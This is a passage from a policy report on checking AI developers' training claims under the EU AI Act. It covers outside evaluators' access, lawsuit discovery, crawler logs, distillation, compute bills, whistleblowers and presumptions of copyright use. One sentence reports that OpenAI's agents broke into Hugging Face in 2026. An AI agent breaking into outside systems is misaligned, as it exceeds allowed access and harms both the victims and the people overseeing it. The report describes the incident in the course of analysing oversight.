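- Information such as earlier test results and "relevant training data", as appropriate
- Enough time, with at least 20 business days given as appropriate in most cases
- An adequate computing budget and engineering support

The provider also may not store or analyse the evaluators' test questions and the model's answers without their permission.

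A provider doesn't need outside evaluators if its model is at least as safe as an earlier one that meets the chapter's conditions. It can also go without them if it searched early, for example with a public call open for 20 business days, and couldn't find anyone qualified. A provider using this second exemption must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risks are acceptable, and justify the omission in its report to the AI Office. The exemption is reasonable while there are few qualified evaluators, but it may leave the newest and least understood risks with the least outside testing.

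The chapter leaves open how much access is adequate. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, propose three levels of access. Black-box access with minimal information might be enough for a minor update, grey-box access with more information for a clearly more capable model, and white-box access with comprehensive information for a very large advance. They think all three can count as "appropriate" under the Code, so a provider could offer the lowest level and argue that it complied.

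Evaluators have sometimes had less time than in the Code's example. Charnock and colleagues report that outside evaluators had a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025. In a week, evaluators can try known attacks but can rarely design new tests or repeat ones that went wrong. Longer access delays the release, and the developer may keep changing the model during that time, so the evaluators may end up reporting on a version that nobody will use.

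Access was also limited after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in the summer of 2026. According to Goyal and colleagues, in the only outside investigation, three researchers worked for six days at OpenAI's offices on seven questions agreed in advance. They couldn't query the main model involved, and OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report.

The right to "relevant training data" could make these evaluations useful for checking training documents too. At the highest level of access that Charnock and colleagues propose, evaluators can run controlled searches of the provider's datasets, for example to check whether it removed dangerous material. But the provider would have both chosen the evaluator and supplied the data.

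## What outside evidence can contradict a developer's account?

A provider can't train a large model alone. It copies pages from other people's websites, rents chips or buys electricity, and employs engineers who may later leave. Some of the people it deals with have records that it can't change. No record covers all of training, but a single one may be enough to refute a claim.

| Record | Claim it can test | Who can obtain it |
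|---|---|---|
| Documents disclosed in a lawsuit | 2, licensed books | The opposing party, and the public if the court unseals them |
| Website logs | 3, opted-out websites | The website's owner, who can share them |
| Usage logs of other AI models | 4, rival models | The rival developer, which can share them |
| Cloud and electricity bills | 1, number of tokens | The AI Office, from the provider or a willing supplier |
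| Accounts from staff | Any of the six | Whoever the employee decides to tell |

### Documents from lawsuits

US courts can make both sides in a civil case hand over relevant internal documents before trial, a process called discovery. Much of what the public knows about the books used to train commercial models comes from discovery.

In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, three authors sued the developer of the Claude models. Judge William Alsup wrote in a June 2025 order that Anthropic had downloaded more than seven million pirated copies of books. Nearly 200,000 came from Books3, at least five million from the pirate library LibGen, and at least two million from the Pirate Library Mirror. Anthropic also bought printed books and scanned them. Alsup ruled that training on the authors' books was fair use under US law, but that this didn't excuse building a permanent library of pirated copies. Anthropic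 then agreed to pay $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 for each of some 480,000 books. The court gave the settlement preliminary approval in September 2025.

*Rapport fait au nom de la commission des affaires culturelles* (Maurel, 2026), a report to the French National Assembly, says Anthropic used millions of these pirated books to train Claude. Alsup's order is more careful and describes a central library from which Anthropic selected various sets of books for training, so a title's presence in the library doesn't prove that Anthropic trained on it. The scanned books would contradict claim 2 more simply, if a provider made it, because buying a paperback doesn't give anyone a licence to train on it. The claim would be false even where the training was lawful.

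*Kadrey v. Meta* shows that a vague statement is hard to contradict, even with a company's internal records. Meta had said that Llama 3.1's training data came from "publicly available sources". Discovery revealed that the company had downloaded books from LibGen and other pirate libraries to train its models, and that some employees were uneasy about it. Meta's description was still arguably true, because anyone can download books from those libraries. In June 2025 Judge Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta on the training itself, mainly because the plaintiffs had little evidence that it harmed the market for their books. He left open a separate claim that Meta had shared pirated files with other users while downloading them.

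The documents also showed what tests on the finished model had largely missed, since researchers could extract almost nothing of Kadrey's own novel from Llama. But discovery requires someone to bring a lawsuit and keep it going, and courts seal many of the documents. A settlement can also remove evidence. Anthropic's requires it to destroy the files it downloaded from the two pirate libraries, which protects the authors but leaves later investigators less to examine.

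European officials and complainants can read whatever a US court publishes, and may be able to get more. AMD filed a competition complaint against its rival Intel with the European Commission, then asked a US court for documents that Intel had disclosed in another lawsuit. The US Supreme Court held in 2004 that the lower court could order Intel to hand them over but didn't have to. The Commission had said it didn't want the court's help, and the lower court then refused the request. A publisher that complains about a model could make a similar request.

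In an EU copyright case, a court can order a company to produce specified evidence only after the claimant has presented reasonably available evidence. Text that a model has memorised can serve as the claimant's evidence. GEMA, which manages music rights in Germany, sued OpenAI over the lyrics of nine German songs, which ChatGPT had reproduced when given simple prompts. In November 2025 the Munich Regional Court compared ChatGPT's answers with the original lyrics and ruled out coincidence because the lyrics were too long and complex. It held that the memorised lyrics inside the model were themselves copies, and that the EU's copyright exception for data mining didn't cover them. The judgment still wasn't final in June 2026, according to *Amendement n° 24* (Bothorel, 2026), a proposed change to a French copyright bill.

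Anyone with an account can collect this evidence, as long as the chatbot isn't looking up the lyrics online. But the method works best for texts that appear on many websites, such as song lyrics, and passages from those texts are weak evidence against claim 2.

### What a website's logs can show

A website's server normally records each request it receives, including the time, the page, the visitor's network address and the name the visitor gives. Suppose a newspaper told all AI crawlers to stay away in March, and its log for April contains 80,000 requests from the language model provider's crawler. To make a convincing case, the newspaper needs three things:

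1. A dated copy of its robots.txt file, preferably from an independent web archive.
2. The original log entries, which many websites delete after a few weeks.
3. Evidence that the requests came from the provider, such as network addresses that the provider has published as its own. The name isn't enough, because anyone can give a crawler someone else's name.

This would refute a statement that the crawler obeyed every robots.txt file, but not claim 3, which is about the training data. The provider may have copied the articles for a search engine, fetched them to answer users' questions, or filtered them out before training. Maurel reports that rightsholders have trouble telling what a crawler is for and can't check in practice whether developers respect their opt-outs.

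A newspaper could close part of this gap by combining its logs with markers planted in its pages. It could show each crawler a different random number. If a provider's model turns out to have learned the number shown only to that provider's crawler, the newspaper has evidence that the provider both crawled its pages and trained on them. The newspaper would have to repeat the number across a great many pages for the model to learn it.

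A server log with no visits from the provider is weak evidence that the provider didn't use the articles. The provider may have taken them from Common Crawl or used a crawler that posed as an ordinary browser. Bruegel's *The European Union is still caught in an AI copyright bind* (2025) cites a large study by Kim and colleagues that found crawlers follow robots.txt only selectively.

Whether the evidence contradicts a developer's account also depends on what counts as opting out. Companies that sign the Code of Practice promise to follow robots.txt. *Copyright & AI* (2026), a post on a technology industry blog, calls robots.txt "robust and universal", but CISAC, the international confederation of authors' societies, calls it "an unacceptable format for opt-outs", as quoted in Open Future's *Squaring the Copyright and AI Circle* (2026). If a publisher has stated its opt-out only in another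 format, a crawler can obey robots.txt and still copy the site. The log would show the visits, but the publisher and the developer would disagree about whether the visits broke any rule.

In its resolution *Copyright and generative artificial intelligence* (2026), the European Parliament asks for crawlers to identify themselves and for AI companies to keep detailed records of their crawling. The newspaper could then compare its log with the provider's. The European Commission is also finishing a study of a central register of opt-outs, according to its *Follow-up to the European Parliament non-legislative resolution on copyright* (2026). If such a register recorded dates, it could show whether an opt-out came before the crawl.

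### What rival developers can see

Training a model on another model's outputs is called distillation. Bruegel observes that developers often extract synthetic training data from other companies' models and seem increasingly secretive about how they produce it. The other company may notice the extraction in its logs, which can show thousands of accounts that send similar prompts around the clock, use the same payment details and ask for long worked answers on every subject.

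Such logs could expose a breach of claim 4 that is too small for a watermark test to detect. Ten million answers of 1,000 tokens each would be less than 0.1% of the language model's training data. But the logs show only that somebody bought the answers. The rival has to link the accounts to the provider, which may have bought access through a reseller. The rival also can't see whether the provider trained on the text or only used it to compare the two models. If the rival's weights are public, the provider can run the rival's model on its own chips and leave no log with anyone else.

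The Next Web reported that in September 2026 three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of distilling American models on an "industrial scale". In November, Reuters reported that Chinese officials had defended distillation as a standard technique in talks with the US. Distillation is common and not in itself illegal, although OpenAI and Anthropic restrict it in their terms of use. Two people familiar with Chinese developers told Reuters that it was one of several reasons Chinese models had caught up, while a US official called it the main reason.

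The officials defend distillation as acceptable, which doesn't help a company that denies doing it. But they weren't speaking for the six companies, and the accusers have an interest in the outcome too. The AI Office would need to see the logs before relying on an accusation like this one. It can't compel a rival to hand them over in an investigation of someone else's model, though a rival that believes it was wronged will probably volunteer them.

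### Bills for computing and electricity

If claim 1 is true, the provider needed its 4,096 chips for about 45 days. At €2 per chip-hour, the rental bill would be about €9 million. A bill for €18 million would suggest 90 days of use, enough to train on 30 trillion tokens. An electricity meter would show a similar difference. If each chip uses 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the servers and cooling, the chips would use about 6 gigawatt-hours in 45 days and about 12 in 90.

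A bill twice the size expected from a developer's account is a good reason to ask questions, but the gap between the two can be larger even when the developer is honest, as the energy figures for Apertus 1.5 showed. The provider might have spent the other 45 days on failed experiments, another model or answering customers' questions.

The provider might explain that it spent the time generating private synthetic data for the model. Claim 1 could then be true, but that computing would push the total over the systemic-risk threshold, and the provider would have to meet the extra duties.

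A provider that owns its chips has no rental bills, so the electricity company may have the best outside record. But the company's meter often covers a whole data centre where many other jobs are running. Data centres in the EU with at least 500 kilowatts of computing equipment must report their annual energy use to a European database, but an annual total can't isolate one training run. Data centres outside the EU, such as those in Texas, don't have to report to it.

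Low bills don't confirm claim 1 either, because the provider could have used a second cluster that the AI Office doesn't know about.

### Employees and complaints

An engineer who worked on the training run may know about the second cluster and can tell the AI Office what to ask for. A tip to request the scheduler logs for the cluster in Norway is more useful than a general allegation that the company lied, because the Office can turn it into a formal request. For claim 5, on the CV tool's 40,000 applications, an employee may be the only person who knows that someone changed 38% to 48% in the datasheet.

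The AI Office opened an online whistleblower tool in November 2025. Developers' staff can report anonymously in any official EU language, attach documents and answer follow-up questions through an encrypted inbox. A former employee may hold a grudge or have seen only part of the project, so her account is most useful when it leads regulators to documents.

Since 2 August 2026, the EU's whistleblower directive has protected people who report breaches of the AI Act. Employers may not dismiss or demote them for reporting, and a confidentiality agreement can't remove this protection. If an employee shows that she made a report and then suffered harm at work, the court presumes that the employer retaliated unless the employer proves it had another reason.

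The protection may help an engineer in San Francisco much less, since they would probably have to rely on American law. California protects certain staff of large AI developers who report catastrophic risks, but reporting a false statement about licensed books is unlikely to qualify.

Anyone can also complain about the CV tool to a market surveillance authority. Only companies that build on the language model, such as the CV tool's provider, have a formal right under the Act to complain about the model to the AI Office. A novelist can write to the Office, but it has no specific duty to treat her letter as a complaint. She can also complain to the model's provider if it has signed the copyright chapter of the Code, which requires a contact point for rightsholders. The European Parliament wants these complaint procedures to have time limits.

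### Presuming that the provider used the work

All this evidence may still leave the novelist short of proof. Some lawmakers therefore want courts to presume that a provider used a work unless it shows otherwise. There are two main versions:

| | European Parliament's proposal | French bill |
|---|---|---|
| What triggers the presumption | The provider hasn't fully disclosed the protected works it used | Some evidence makes the use plausible |
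| What the court presumes | Use in training or in answering users' questions | Use by the provider of the model or system |
| Status in December 2026 | A request to the Commission | Passed by the Senate, not yet debated by the full Assembly |

The Parliament adopted its resolution on 10 March 2026 by 460 votes to 71, with 88 abstentions, according to Lacourt (2026), in *European Parliament resolution on copyright and generative AI*. The resolution isn't binding. It asks for a list of every protected work, which is much more disclosure than the AI Act requires. A provider that had filled in the Commission's template perfectly would still face the presumption.

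Under the French bill, the novelist would need at least one piece of evidence to shift the burden of proof. The Conseil d'État's *Avis sur une proposition de loi* (2026), an opinion from the body that advises the state on draft laws, lists examples such as the model's answers, scientific articles and documents disclosed in foreign lawsuits. At the Conseil d'État's suggestion, the bill covers providers of AI systems as well as providers of models, so the novelist could sue the CV tool's maker over a book that the other company had used. The tool's maker could then bring that company into the case.

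The Conseil d'État stresses that the court would presume only that the work was used, and would still have to decide whether the use was illegal. EU law allows data mining of works the provider can lawfully access, unless their owners have opted out. The EU's Court of Justice is considering how this exception applies to AI, and Maurel expected a ruling in early 2027.

The French Senate passed the bill unanimously in April 2026. The National Assembly failed to reach it in June and ran out of time to debate it on 19 November, according to Journal du Net's *La proposition de loi Darcos n'a pas pu être examinée* (2026).

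### Can a provider prove that it didn't use a book?

Alexandre Rudoni, a lawyer at Hogan Lovells Cadwalader, argues in Journal du Net's *Présomption d'utilisation* (2026) that the French bill requires developers to prove a negative, which is impossible. Maurel replies that developers choose their data and are responsible for keeping it traceable.

Both are partly right. A court-appointed expert can search the training text for one named novel in less than a day, so proving that the novel is absent is far easier than proving claim 2 as a whole. But the provider also has to show that it trained on nothing but that text, which even an honest provider would struggle to do without deposited hashes and a training record.

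Rudoni also asks why anyone needs a presumption when a claimant can already request an expert. A presumption matters most when the provider has deleted its data, because the expert then finds nothing and the novelist loses under the ordinary rules. With a presumption, the provider would lose, so it would have a reason to keep records that the AI Act doesn't clearly require. That seems fair for future models, but harsh on developers who deleted their data before anyone proposed the rule.

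Rudoni's objection to what triggers the presumption is stronger. The bill counts resemblance between a work and the model's output as evidence, and he points out that works of the same genre nearly always resemble each other. Maurel would even accept output "in the style of" an artist as evidence. Statistical evidence could mislead a judge too. In the earlier example with 10,000 unlicensed books, a membership test flagged 109, and the provider had used only 10 of them. If a flag were enough to make use plausible, the other 99 authors would also benefit from the presumption.

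The two also disagree about how many lawsuits would follow. Rudoni fears "copyright trolling", while Maurel thinks the cost of going to court will deter weak claims and that providers will buy licences to avoid disputes. The Parliament's version would weaken that deterrent, because a provider that lost would also pay the other side's reasonable legal costs.

Bruegel doubts that licensing can work for small websites, since negotiating with millions of owners could cost more than the licences are worth. Industry groups have warned that some models could become unavailable in France, but Boero (2026) notes in *Les Français privés de certaines IA ?* that they didn't name any such models.

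The French Assembly's committee rejected a compromise, *Amendement n° AC9* (Bothorel, 2026), that would have lifted the presumption for providers that met the AI Act's transparency duties. The compromise would have given providers a reason to publish better summaries. But a false summary can look complete, so a court would have had to check whether the summary was true before knowing which rule applied.

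### What the Commission may propose

In its reply to the Parliament, the Commission neither accepted nor rejected the presumption. It promised to look at ways to strengthen rightsholders' position in enforcement and help them get information. Its call for evidence closed in June with 432 responses. Open Future classified them with a language model and counted 185 that wanted developers to disclose individual works and 13 that preferred summaries. Many rightsholders proposed the presumption as a fallback for when developers don't disclose enough. Rightsholders sent more than half of the responses, so these counts reflect what organised groups want.

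A more detailed consultation ran from 29 September to 3 November 2026, according to the European Commission's *La Commission sollicite un retour d'information sur les défis*. MLex's *Copyright-AI licensing, remuneration, deepfakes, online piracy open for input in EU* (2026) reports that a legislative proposal could follow in early 2027.

Even if the EU adopts a presumption, it will mainly help people who sue over copyright. The AI Office couldn't use it to check the number of tokens or the CV tool's data. The Office also couldn't fine a provider for lying about claim 2 just because the provider had lost a copyright case, since a court can apply the presumption without finding out which books were in the training data.
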